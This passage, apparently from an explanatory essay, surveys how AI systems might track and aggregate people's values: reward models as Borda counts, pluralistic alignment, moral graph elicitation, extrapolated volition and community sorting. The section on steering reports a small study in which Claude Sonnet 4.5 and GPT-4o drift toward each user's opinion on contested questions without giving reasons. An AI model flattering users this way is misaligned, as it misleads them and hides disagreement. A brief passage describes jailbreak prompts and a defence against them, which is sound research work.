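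A jury recruited after such a campaign would include many contented parents, and an AI system that followed the jury would serve them well. But the jurors' weights would reflect only what they now wanted, not how they came to want it, so the system would be carrying out the government's plan.

Developers could try to count only the changes that people endorse on reflection, but Pettigrew asks when people would have to endorse them. If it is enough to endorse a preference while holding it, some addicts will count as autonomous. If people must endorse it beforehand, many parents will not count as autonomous, because they did not want the values they gained by becoming parents. It is also unclear whether autonomy belongs to a whole person or to each successive self. If Tom at 24 asks an assistant to keep him away from the church and Tom at 34 wants to go, the assistant can respect the younger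 Tom's request only by restricting the older Tom.

Other researchers object that merely following people's values is too passive. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, argue that it tends to reinforce the status quo, including moral mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. They want AI systems to learn how moral progress happens, and use the abolition of slavery as an example of such progress. They trained language models on texts from each of nine centuries, from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, and set three tasks:

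- following values as they change;
- predicting later values from earlier ones;
- interacting with a simulated population whose values change partly in response to the AI.

The early results don't show that predicting values works better than following them. Updating to current values did best in some tests, and a more complex form of extrapolation did best in others. Simply continuing the latest trend consistently did worse than at least one of these methods. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. The texts were almost entirely in English, and the historical models could reflect past trends in values only to a limited extent.

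A deeper problem is that the tasks measure progress by closeness to the values of later centuries. This avoids building in a particular moral view, but it assumes that later values are better. If a society became crueller, a system would score well for predicting the cruelty and encouraging it early. Objectivists and subjectivists could both deny that this was progress, but they would have to base that judgment on something other than which values came later.

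*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) takes a position between following and predicting. It says people should deliberately change the goals they give to AI as they identify moral mistakes, and that letting those goals drift unintentionally would be a serious mistake. This leaves the decision with people, who will often disagree about whether a change corrects a mistake or makes one.

Tracking people's values therefore seems most respectful when they changed for reasons they could examine and the system did not push them. Developers could get some evidence of whether the system influenced people by comparing the values of heavy users with those of similar people who rarely use it. If only the heavy users' values had changed, the system might be causing the change it is meant to track.

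Using predictions requires more caution, because acting on a forecast can help make it true. Suppose an AI adviser predicted that most of the town would be devout in thirty years, and the council therefore built the chapel now. Children would grow up with a chapel and no concert hall, and the forecast might come true partly because Ines never had the chance to show them what a concert hall offers.

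## How AI models represent people who disagree

An AI system that follows people's values as they change also has to represent people who disagree with each other. Developers usually teach chatbots what people want by asking many people which of two responses to a request is better, then pooling their answers. Two people may choose differently for reasons that neither would give up, but the standard method still treats their choices as evidence about a single measure of how good each response is.

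### One score for everybody

Developers call this method *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. They first fit a *reward model*, which gives every response a score, and then train the chatbot to write responses that score well. If responses *a* and *b* have scores *u*(*a*) and *u*(*b*), the usual reward model assumes that people prefer *a* with probability

exp(*u*(*a*)) / [exp(*u*(*a*)) + exp(*u*(*b*))]

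Equal scores predict an even split of choices between two responses. A lead of 1 predicts that 73 per cent of choices will go to the higher-scoring response, and a lead of 2 predicts 88 per cent.

This means an even split among raters always looks like a sign that two responses are about equally good. Suppose somebody asks for words of comfort after a death, and half the raters want the response to include a prayer while the other half strongly object to one. A response with a prayer and one without would get equal scores, even though no rater thinks they are equally good.

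*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. One example is the identity of the person making each choice, because developers usually pool comparisons anonymously. The paper proves that a reward model fitted to such data ranks responses by Borda count, which is a voting rule, so developers are using a voting rule even if they never considered one.

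A response's *win rate* is how often people prefer it to another response, averaged over all the others. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each response's predicted win rate matches its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by win rate. Win rate is a rescaled Borda count, which gives a response one point each time a person ranks it above another.

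Suppose five people rank three draft answers about the schoolhouse. Three rank them hall, shelter, chapel, and two rank them shelter, chapel, hall.

| Draft recommends | Wins against the other two | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | 60% against shelter, 60% against chapel | 60% |
| Shelter | 40% against hall, 100% against chapel | 70% |
| Chapel | 40% against hall, 0% against shelter | 20% |

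The shelter gets the highest score even though a majority prefers the hall to either the shelter or the chapel. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that AI training inherits from the Borda count. Without the chapel draft, the hall would have won. Developers can therefore change which of two responses wins by adding a third that hardly anyone likes.

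In this example the Borda count helps the minority, who rank the hall last. But it can also make a minority's strong objection disappear. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a government award for students from low-income families. Suppose ten students compare an answer that mentions the grant with one that leaves it out, and that we could somehow measure what each answer is worth to them on a common scale:

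| | Mentions the grant | Leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to each of 8 well-off students | 0 | 1 |
| Worth to each of 2 poorer students | 20 | 0 |
| Average worth | 4 | 0.8 |
| Share of students who prefer it | 20% | 80% |

The chatbot learns to leave out the grant. The developers would collect the same data even if the grant mattered a hundred times more to the two poorer students. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that learns scores from such comparisons alone can always rank responses by their average worth, even with unlimited data.

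Developers could also ask people how much they care, but using the answers would require comparing how strongly different people feel. Ignoring strength of feeling also has the advantage of stopping a few people with extreme preferences from getting their way. If Joseph wanted the elders in charge more than anything else, a system that weighed intensity might have to give his preference a lot of weight. But raters can still exaggerate their dislike of a rival response, as Ines did with the shelter.

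The proof assumes that every pair of responses comes up equally often. Real training departs from this assumption because the possible responses are practically endless and the model changes while developers collect data. The Borda result is therefore best understood as what the method tends towards.

### Keeping the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range indicates that people judged the response by different standards. The team tested this method on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. When each group's data was used alone, differences between responses explained 89 and 77 per cent of the variation in scores. When the data was combined without labels showing which standard each rater had used, the figure fell to 53 per cent, so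 the method detected the conflict.

Scoring each response by the bottom of its range also helped against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to the safe one 25 per cent of the time, and one version of the new method cut this to 13 per cent. Scoring this way comes close to giving every standard a veto, which makes sense for dangerous requests but would be little use for the schoolhouse, since each option has residents who strongly oppose it.

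Developers can also keep every rating instead of reducing them to a majority verdict. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. People who rated the same response gave different ratings in 85 per cent of cases, although some may have differed only between "agree" and "strongly agree" on a five-point scale. Models trained on every rating reduced toxic language about 53 per cent more than models trained on majority verdicts.

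Part of that gain may come from having more data, because majority voting reduces several ratings to one. A model's language can also become less toxic without representing people more fairly. Men rated the responses as 18 per cent less toxic than women did, so what counts as an improvement depends partly on who rates the responses.

### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model could represent people who disagree.

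A model has *Overton pluralism* if it presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. If asked about the schoolhouse, such a model would present the case for the chapel, the shelter and the hall. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a single small model to do this. An earlier method combined several models that each represented one community.

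Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. If 3 per cent of the town wants rule by the elders, as Joseph does, a 2 per cent threshold for "significant" includes his view and a 5 per cent threshold leaves it out. Presenting views side by side can also make a fringe opinion look as well supported as a common one.

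A model has *distributional pluralism* if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 40 per cent of residents want the chapel, the model recommends the chapel in 40 per cent of conversations. Such a model is useful for simulating a population, for example to try out a survey before running it. Researchers often test for distributional pluralism by comparing models' answers with opinion polls, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

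A model's recommendations depend heavily on which population it matches. A model that matched the whole country might rarely recommend a chapel, even if most of the town wanted one. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends stating separately how a model should respond to disagreement and whose judgments define success. A model that matches a population will also repeat harmful opinions as often as people in that population hold them, unless someone filters them out.

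A model has *steerable pluralism* if it can faithfully adopt a chosen viewpoint. Ruth could ask for advice from a Christian perspective, and Daniel from a utilitarian one. Developers still decide which viewpoints are available, and broad labels can lead to stereotyping. A model steered towards "Christian" might recommend the chapel to a Christian who thinks God wants the town to house the poor. Ali and colleagues found considerable disagreement within every group they compared. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

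Steering can also turn into flattery. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) points out that a model can express every view in the population and still agree with each person it talks to. Ruth hears that the chapel is an excellent idea, Daniel hears the same about the shelter, and neither learns why anyone would disagree. In a small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both tended to move towards the user's opinion on contested questions and seldom gave a good reason for doing so. The paper recommends that models admit the limits of a view, point out conflicts between values, and change position only in response to reasons.

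OpenAI's rules for its models seem to draw on more than one kind of pluralism. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. The blogger thezvi lists the headings of the February 2025 version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Under these headings, models should "assume an objective point of view" but also present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion, which sounds like steerability. Other headings set limits, such as not contributing to violent extremism or helping anyone target people with political manipulation. If subjectivism is true, there is no objective answer to whether worship matters more than music, but a model can still report accurately who believes what and why.

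### When one action has to serve everybody

All three kinds of pluralism work best when a model talks to people one at a time, and they help much less when a single decision binds everyone.

| Kind | In separate conversations | When the town must choose one use |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Everyone sees all the reasonable options | The council gets a list and still has to choose |
| Distributional | Each option comes up in proportion to its support | One answer works like a lottery |
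| Steerable | Each person gets advice from a viewpoint they chose | Whoever sets the viewpoint largely decides the result |

Across a thousand conversations, a model that recommends the chapel 40 per cent of the time accurately represents a town where 40 per cent of residents want it. If the council asks only once and follows the recommendation, the chapel has a 40 per cent chance of being chosen. That may be fair in the way that drawing a resident's name is fair, but the council should know that it is holding a lottery. It could instead use the model's most common answer, which would be a plurality vote.

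An AI system that acts for a whole group needs an aggregation rule, such as the voting rules in Freedman's juries, and someone with the authority to choose it. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues for this reason that alignment is a problem of governance as well as engineering. A system can have a well-specified objective and be fully transparent but still benefit one group while harming another. LaCroix thinks the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what tradeoffs.

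### Preferences that nobody can express

People can only compare the responses they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) examined whether AI models offer enough variety for people's disagreements to show up. The study, known as Community Alignment after the dataset it produced, began with a survey of 15,000 people. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

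The researchers prepared 60 everyday requests, such as asking for travel recommendations or help with writing. Each participant saw 20 of them and picked a favourite from four responses to each. One response was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The researchers had curated the other three so that one was balanced and two expressed opposite values.

The analysis focused on two dimensions along which values vary most in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from *survival* values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to values that emphasize self-expression. On each dimension, participants scored 0 for choosing the traditional or survival response, 0.5 for the balanced one and 1 for the secular or self-expressive one. The researchers averaged these scores.

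The researchers then had 21 AI models answer the same requests freely, 20 times each. GPT-4o judged where the answers fell on each dimension. It was right 80 to 91 per cent of the time on responses the researchers had already labelled.

In every country, people's scores centred on "balanced" but spread widely in all directions. The models' English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive. Only 41 per cent of people scored at or above the models' lowest score on each of the two dimensions. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, while in Hindi some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

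The other 59 per cent did not necessarily dislike what the models wrote. The main analysis left out every occasion when a participant preferred the default Llama answer, and someone who would choose a religious reply to grief may still find a secular one comforting. The finding is about range, where the difference between people and models is large.

The narrow range also affects training. When a model wrote four responses to a request in the usual way, at least one was a traditional response only 15 per cent of the time on average, and at least one was a survival response 30 per cent of the time. If none of the four mentions faith, Ruth can't choose one that does, and no voting rule can recover that preference from her choice.

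When Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write all four responses together and make them represent diverse values, the figures rose to 60 per cent for traditional responses and 53 per cent for survival ones. They then tried to train models towards each of the four values, using GPT-4o to simulate a person who held that value. Models fine-tuned on ordinary responses beat the originals only about half the time, no better than chance, while those fine-tuned on the more varied responses won about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Prompting one model for variety worked better than pooling ordinary responses from 21 different models.

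The researchers used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can study how people disagree about the same responses and compare the results of different aggregation rules.

### Asking which values are wiser

Another approach is to ask people about their values directly, as Anthropic did in 2023 when it let members of the public propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that this tends to reward vague statements, for example that the AI should always do the right thing. They also object to averaging values, because people learn over their lives and an average would discard what they have learned.

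Their alternative, *moral graph elicitation*, has four steps:

1. A chatbot asks a participant how an AI should respond to a difficult request, and what they would pay attention to in responding.
2. It turns the answers into a *values card*, a short list of things that the participant considers worth attending to for their own sake.
3. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one participant's value to another's, and participants say whether the person in the story became wiser.
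4. If most of them say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second. The values and arrows together form the *moral graph*.

The researchers rank the values using PageRank, a method originally designed to rank web pages. If Ines judges value B wiser than value A, and Daniel judges value C wiser than B, then C gains support from both judgments. The researchers compare this to filling a job by following a chain of referrals, whereas an ordinary vote would ask everybody to name a candidate.

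In a trial of the method, a representative sample of 500 Americans considered requests about parenting, the weapons carried by the January 6 rioters, and a Christian girl considering an abortion. The median participant took 15 minutes. The result was a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. About 89 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their own value had a fair position in the graph.

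The ranking may also reflect relevant experience. In 60 interviews, participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The value these participants expressed most often, "informed autonomy", rose to the top under PageRank as the researchers added more people's judgments, but slipped slightly when the researchers counted direct votes instead. This result is encouraging but covers only one value on one topic.

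It is less clear that people with opposing values had reached agreement. Participants were deciding how an AI should talk to a frightened girl, and people can agree on that while disagreeing about abortion. The researchers also left unresolved conflicts out of the graph, which they say happened about 4 per cent of the time. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been responding partly to its storytelling. When participants judged whether their value's position was fair, they saw one value ranked above it and one below, which may have made a low ranking easier to accept.

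The method also limits what counts as a value. The researchers treat "follow the word of the religious leader" as a rule, not a value, and the chatbot asks what good the rule makes possible. Joseph might end up with a card about helping people find someone wiser to talk to, which leaves out his belief that the elders have authority from God. He could fairly say that the interview had replaced his value with one his neighbours would find easier to accept.

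Participants also judged it wiser to help people articulate their own understanding than to give them a list of diverse viewpoints. An Overton-pluralistic model provides roughly such a list, so the public may not want the kind of pluralism that researchers design. The study's researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph when they published, so the trial shows what people thought of the process, not whether they would accept an AI that followed its results.

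### Whether people would agree if they knew more

Moral graph elicitation relies on people recognising wiser values when they see them. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) made a more ambitious proposal, that the first goal of a superintelligent AI should be to work out what people would want if they were wiser.

Yudkowsky begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A does what he asked but doesn't really help him. Yudkowsky uses *volition* to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

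*Coherent extrapolated volition* applies this idea to everybody. It is what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would predict how people's wishes would develop under these conditions and then act on the wishes that fit together. Yudkowsky identifies three things that make such predictions less trustworthy:

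- *Spread*: a person's wishes could develop in several different ways.
- *Muddle*: the wishes contradict themselves, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana.
- *Distance*: the person today would find it hard to understand or accept what their wiser self wants.

Under coherence, a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people could beat a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. The two students who need the Pell Grant would therefore have a better chance than they do under the Borda count. But the AI would have to compare how strongly different people care, and Yudkowsky doesn't explain how.

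The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Where people's future wishes were unpredictable, it would keep their options open. If it predicted that Tom would probably want a chapel when he was 34, it would have a weak reason to build one now but a better reason to keep one possible. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the AI should stop rather than guess.

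Yudkowsky didn't think people should treat each other this way. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human friend should accept his answer, because people are too unreliable at such predictions and too fond of interfering for someone else's good. He thought an AI needed different precautions.

### Planning for lasting disagreement

In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that rational people would eventually agree on one set of values, given enough time, information and freedom from bias. They call this idea the "Axiom of Rational Convergence" and argue that it underlies coherent extrapolated volition and much other work on AI safety. In their view, such work treats disagreement as a mistake that better reasoning would correct, and risks coercing anyone whose outlook doesn't fit the chosen model of rationality.

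Leibo and colleagues argue that deep disagreements often survive more education, information and time to think. This is a good reason not to plan on agreement soon, but it is weaker evidence about what people would want under Yudkowsky's conditions, which nobody has ever met. Leibo and colleagues themselves think convergence should be studied empirically rather than assumed.

They borrow an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large quilt out of many different pieces. Societies hold together, they say, through conventions, laws and institutions that manage conflict, and people can follow these without sharing values. An AI system should likewise behave appropriately in the setting where it works. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be unacceptable from technical support. Their *appropriateness framework* has four principles:

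- *Contextual grounding*: the system needs information about its setting, such as who is present, what their roles are and what local customs apply.
- *Community customization*: communities can shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- *Continual adaptation*: the system keeps learning from approval and disapproval as norms change.
- *Polycentric governance*: users, app developers, platforms and regulators share authority over how systems behave.

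Leibo and colleagues answer the charge of relativism by saying that norms vary, but people can still study rigorously which arrangements let different communities live together. This is a reasonable answer if the aim is to avoid destructive conflict. But a society can be stable because a powerful group frightens everyone else into obedience, and Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that coercion can help hold a society together. To explain what would be wrong with a peaceful town under Joseph's elders, they need some value besides stability. They reject the view that "anything goes" and appeal to widely held procedural norms and the condemnation of extreme acts. Those norms would limit what communities could customize, and somebody would have to decide where the limits were.

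### Acting only where values cohere

Supporters of extrapolation can reply that Leibo and colleagues have misdescribed it. Yudkowsky's AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and no one's strong disagreement outweighs that agreement. If Ruth, Daniel and Ines would still disagree about the schoolhouse after a thousand years of reflection, the AI would leave the schoolhouse alone. The proposal also doesn't require one true set of values. It starts from what people want, so a subjectivist can accept it.

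This reading of Yudkowsky seems right, and it answers the charge that extrapolation assumes everyone will agree. But someone still has to decide how the extrapolation works before the AI can find where values cohere. "Growing up further together" could mean centuries of open debate or a few decades in which the most persuasive groups win. Yudkowsky allows that some social influences, such as trashy television, may not be worth including, and Joseph might say the same about secular universities. Different choices could produce agreement on different things, and the designers might not notice that their own culture had shaped what they counted as wiser.

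Yudkowsky proposes that people's extrapolated wishes should also determine how to extrapolate them, and that the AI could rewrite its procedure accordingly. But the AI would still need an initial procedure to discover those wishes. Seth Baum raises a similar problem about who gets to vote on who gets to vote.

Doing nothing also favours the existing arrangement, just as Gaus's fallback of having no rule does. An AI that could end homelessness would be making a significant choice by not doing so, even if its designers saw this as respecting disagreement.

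The two proposals might not differ much over the schoolhouse. Yudkowsky's AI would probably find no coherent wish and leave the decision to the town, while Leibo and colleagues would leave it to the town's institutions from the start. The proposals differ more over an AI that answers residents separately. Under community customization, Ruth's congregation could have an assistant that follows the congregation's norms, and Ines's friends could have one that follows theirs. How well each assistant represented its users would then depend on how much those users agreed with one another.

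## Sorting people into like-minded communities

If Ruth's congregation and Ines's friends each had their own AI assistant, neither assistant would have to combine the two groups' values. Likewise, if people with similar values lived in the same towns, each town could make decisions that suited most of its residents, and the towns wouldn't all need the same answer.

### One hundred people, two communities

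Suppose 100 people have to choose between A and B. Sixty want A and 40 want B, so A wins a majority vote and 60 people are satisfied. They then divide into two communities, and each holds its own vote.

| | Want A | Want B | Decision | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 60 | 40 | A | 60 |
| First community | 50 | 5 | A | 50 |
| Second community | 10 | 35 | B | 35 |

The two votes satisfy 85 people, although nobody has changed their mind.

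Sorting does not change the diversity of society as a whole. If wanting A counts as 1 and wanting B as 0, the variance in a group is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share who want A. For all 100 people this is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It is 0.08 in the first community and 0.17 in the second. The average of these, weighted by community size, is the *within-community diversity*, about 0.12. The other 0.12 is *between-community diversity*, because 91 per cent of the first community want A and only 22 per cent of the second do. Two people picked at random from the whole population disagree about 48 per cent of the time, while two from the same community disagree about 25 per cent of the time.

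The split leaves the ten A supporters in the second community worse off, because they got the option they wanted before and now don't, while 35 B supporters gain. The split helps only because the second community has a different majority. If A supporters had outnumbered B supporters in both communities, both would have chosen A and the total would still be 60.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

The philosopher Robert Nozick defended a version of this idea in his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He began with a thought experiment in which anyone can create a world, and the people in it, by imagining them. Those people have the same power, so they can leave for worlds of their own. The creator may not choose the inhabitants' preferences, because it would then be easy to imagine people who loved the place. A world is *stable* if none of its inhabitants can imagine another stable world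 they would rather live in.

Bader explains in *The framework for utopia* that Nozick's utopias are the stable worlds, because everyone in a stable world considers it the best they could have. There would be many of them. Even people who share the same values would need different worlds if they weighted those values differently.

Real people can found and join communities, though they can't imagine a new world and move there. Nozick's framework for utopia is therefore a *minimal state*, which protects people from force and theft and enforces contracts. Within it, communities can be as strict or as unusual as their members like. Nozick also thought it "enormously unlikely" that anyone could plan an ideal society, even if a single ideal pattern existed (quoted in Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick*, 2023).

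The analogy with imagined worlds holds only if leaving costs nothing and nobody is forced to stay. If Ines remains in a town full of churchgoers because she can't sell her house, the town may be stable, but it isn't her utopia. Bader points out that a larger state might meet these conditions better than a minimal one, for example by making it cheaper to move.

The framework also leaves out what people want for others. Nozick distinguished people who are content to let others live differently from missionaries, who want to persuade them, and imperialists, who would force them. Joseph could live under the church elders with anyone who chose to join him, but he couldn't make Daniel obey them. Bader defends this restriction because everyone could in principle have the community they want for themselves, whereas their wishes for others often conflict. This restriction resembles the proposal to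 ignore what Prude and Lewd think of each other's reading. Bader accepts that the framework is still imposed on anyone who would prefer a different one.

Other critics doubt that the minimal state would be a utopia. Wolff, in *Robert Nozick, Libertarianism, And Utopia*, argues that for many old, sick or poor people, a minimal state with a free market would be closer to a nightmare. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks that Nozick's utopia is possible only without a state.

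### Tiebout's model of moving between towns

The economist Charles Tiebout had reached a similar idea by thinking about local taxes. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, Tiebout (1956) argued that people show which public services they want by choosing where to live. Parents might pick a town that spends heavily on schools, and a golfer might pick one with a public course. He was responding to economists who had argued that a government can't easily learn how much people want services such as parks and policing, because anyone can understate their interest and hope that others will pay.

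This gives people less reason to misreport their preferences than they have under the Borda count, because in Tiebout's model Ines could misreport hers only by living in a town she didn't want.

Tiebout listed seven assumptions:

- People can move freely to the town that best suits their preferences, and those preferences are fixed.
- They know how towns differ in their taxes and services.
- They have many towns to choose from.
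- Nobody has to live near a job, because everyone lives on income from investments.
- One town's services don't help or harm another town.
- Each town has an ideal size, at which its services cost least per person.
- Towns below their ideal size try to attract people, and towns above it try to lose them.

A town's ideal size depends on a resource it can't expand. In Tiebout's example, a town of 13,000 people needs 500 yards of beach and has 600. A second group of 13,000 with the same tastes can't fit, so they have to find a similar town or settle for a different kind.

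Tiebout acknowledged that real people have neither full knowledge nor fixed preferences. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* partly addresses the lack of knowledge. It uses a survey of over 500 households to argue that a minority of well-informed movers may be enough, because towns that compete for them will improve services for everyone. This could work for rubbish collection, where most people want the same thing at a low price. It would help Ines less, because she needs to find the town whose residents share her love of music.

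Tiebout also considered an extreme version in which the number of towns is unlimited and larger towns are no cheaper to run per person. Each person could then form a one-person town, which he thought made the solution trite. But matching people on more than a few questions pushes the model toward such towns. Ten independent yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, so in a region of 1,000 people, at least 24 combinations would have no residents.

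### Archipelago

The blogger Scott Alexander proposed another version in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), reproduced by Slate Star Codex Abridged. He starts from the liberal principle that people may do as they like unless they harm others. If "harm" covers only violence and theft, the law can't restrict tobacco advertising, even if the advertising leads more people to smoke. But counting indirect harm lets people claim that whatever they dislike damages society, and they soon fight over whom to ban.

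Alexander imagines that a wizard reveals a chain of uninhabited islands and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Religious conservatives could found a community with only wholesome films, and people who want to lose weight could found one where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts in the staff room. No group would first have to win an argument about what is good for society.

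A central government, which Alexander calls UniGov, would still have plenty to do. It would:

- stop communities from attacking each other or causing serious pollution elsewhere;
- stop them from broadcasting to communities that don't want their media;
- give a free ticket to anyone who wants to leave, and punish a community that tries to stop them;
- regulate how communities raise children, and send every child a teacher to explain the alternatives;
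- tax people who use one community's expensive schools and then move away to avoid paying for them.

UniGov therefore faces the same dispute about indirect harm, because somebody must decide how much pollution is too much and which messages count as unwanted contact. The visiting teacher is supposed to give children a basic view of the world free of brainwashing, but Joseph would probably say the teacher was brainwashing them. Alexander imagines that the islanders would be intensely patriotic about UniGov because it lets them live as they wish, which would mean they share at least one important value.

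Alexander doubted that people would use their right to leave. Americans can easily move to another state, and many can move abroad, but he observed that few do for political reasons. Homes, friends, relatives and jobs keep most people where they are. He treated Archipelago as a pure case to compare with real societies, and thought subcultures and online groups were a more realistic way to get closer to it.

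| | Who manages relations between communities | What lets people leave | What it assumes about values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | A minimal state | A right to leave, unless they have contracted to stay | Present preferences are the standard |
| Tiebout | Nobody, in the basic model | Free movement and an income that doesn't depend on a job | Preferences are fixed |
| Archipelago | UniGov | Free tickets and lessons about other communities | Everyone can accept UniGov's authority |

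### Do people in similar communities trust each other more?

Sorting might satisfy more people in each vote. It might also make people trust their neighbours more and be readier to pay for things they share. Most of the evidence on the second benefit is about ethnic diversity, which is only loosely related to diversity of values.

*Ethnic Diversity and Social Trust* (Dinesen, Schaeffer and Sønderskov, 2020) is the best summary of the evidence on trust. This meta-analysis combined 1,001 estimates from 87 studies and found that trust was lower on average in more ethnically diverse places. The correlation between diversity and trust was −0.026 after adjustment for other factors. It couldn't be close to −1, because only about 5 to 10 per cent of the variation in trust is between places, and the rest is between people in the same place. Even allowing for this, the effect is small. The researchers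 roughly estimate that diversity explains less than 1 per cent of the differences in trust between places.

The relationship between diversity and trust was about twice as strong for trust in neighbours as for trust in strangers. It was almost three times as strong when studies measured diversity in a neighbourhood as when they measured it across a whole country. This is relevant to sorting, which changes who lives in a neighbourhood without changing the country's overall diversity.

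Most of the studies measured trust at a single point in time, so they can't show that diversity caused the lower trust. People who were already less trusting may have ended up in more diverse areas. Poverty and crime are other possible explanations, although statistical controls generally changed the results only slightly.

The implications for values are less clear. Dinesen and colleagues discuss several reasons why diversity might reduce trust. One is that different ethnic groups have fewer goals in common, so people expect less from working together. If that is the main reason, sorting by values might increase trust directly. But people may instead be wary of neighbours who look different, or find it hard to communicate without a shared language. Sorting by values would then do little to increase trust, since Ruth, Daniel and Ines could share an ethnic background and a language and still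 want three different buildings.

The evidence on public services is also mixed. Schaeffer's *Ethnic diversity, public goods provision and social cohesion* reviewed more than 480 findings from 172 studies because earlier reviews had been inconclusive. In *Public goods and diversity in democracies and non‐democracies*, Raabe, Sander and Schneider (2024) found that more diverse democracies spent less on health and had lower life expectancy, while the link was weak or absent in other countries. They explain this with a model in which parties competing for votes can win more by offering private benefits when voters want different public services. In the model, this effect is weaker where ordinary people have little power.

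Published results may slightly exaggerate the harms of diversity. *Population Diversity and Economic Growth* (Sintos, 2025) examined 83 studies of a related question and found a mild bias towards publishing negative effects. Overall, the evidence makes it plausible that similar neighbours cooperate a little more easily, but it gives no reason to expect a large gain from sorting people by values.

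### What it costs to be small

Sorting people can raise costs, which the example with 100 people did not show. If A and B are buildings, each community needs its own, and fewer people share the cost of each one.

Spolaore (2012), in *The Economics of Political Borders*, describes a trade-off in population size. Public services usually cost less per person in a larger population, because many of their costs are the same however many people use them. Smaller countries tend to have governments that are larger relative to their economies, and a study of Japanese municipalities found big savings from size. But a larger population usually disagrees more about what its government should do.

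Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore modelled this trade-off in *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997) by placing people along a line and dividing it into countries. The Independent Institute explains that a person's position represents both where they live and what policies they prefer, so people near a country's centre get a government closer to the one they want than people near its borders do.

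As a simple example with invented numbers, suppose 1,200 people live evenly spaced along a 12-kilometre road, which they divide into towns of equal length. Each town's government costs $18,000 a year regardless of the town's size, and residents share the cost equally. Its policies suit someone at the town's midpoint, and other residents lose the equivalent of $20 a year for every kilometre they live from it.

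| Number of towns | Tax per person | Average loss from unsuitable policies | Average total | Total for someone at a town's edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15 | $60 | $75 | $135 |
| 2 | $30 | $30 | $60 | $90 |
| 3 | $45 | $20 | $65 | $85 |
| 4 | $60 | $15 | $75 | $90 |
| 6 | $90 | $10 | $100 | $110 |

Two towns are best on average. With six, people get policies close to what they want but pay more in tax than the better fit is worth to them. But people at the edges do best with three towns. If they could force a further split, there would be more towns than is best overall. Alesina and Spolaore similarly found that democracy would tend to produce too many countries. Their model also implies that democratisation leads to secessions, and that the number of countries grows as economies become more integrated, because a small country suffers less from its size if its businesses can sell abroad.

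Calling two towns "best" requires measuring each person's dissatisfaction on a common scale and adding up the results. Sorting seemed to make such interpersonal comparisons unnecessary. Bader raises a related problem for Nozick. When not everyone can have their ideal community, somebody has to weigh one person's loss against other people's gains. For example, a community of musicians might survive only if its one doctor stayed, but the doctor might want to leave.

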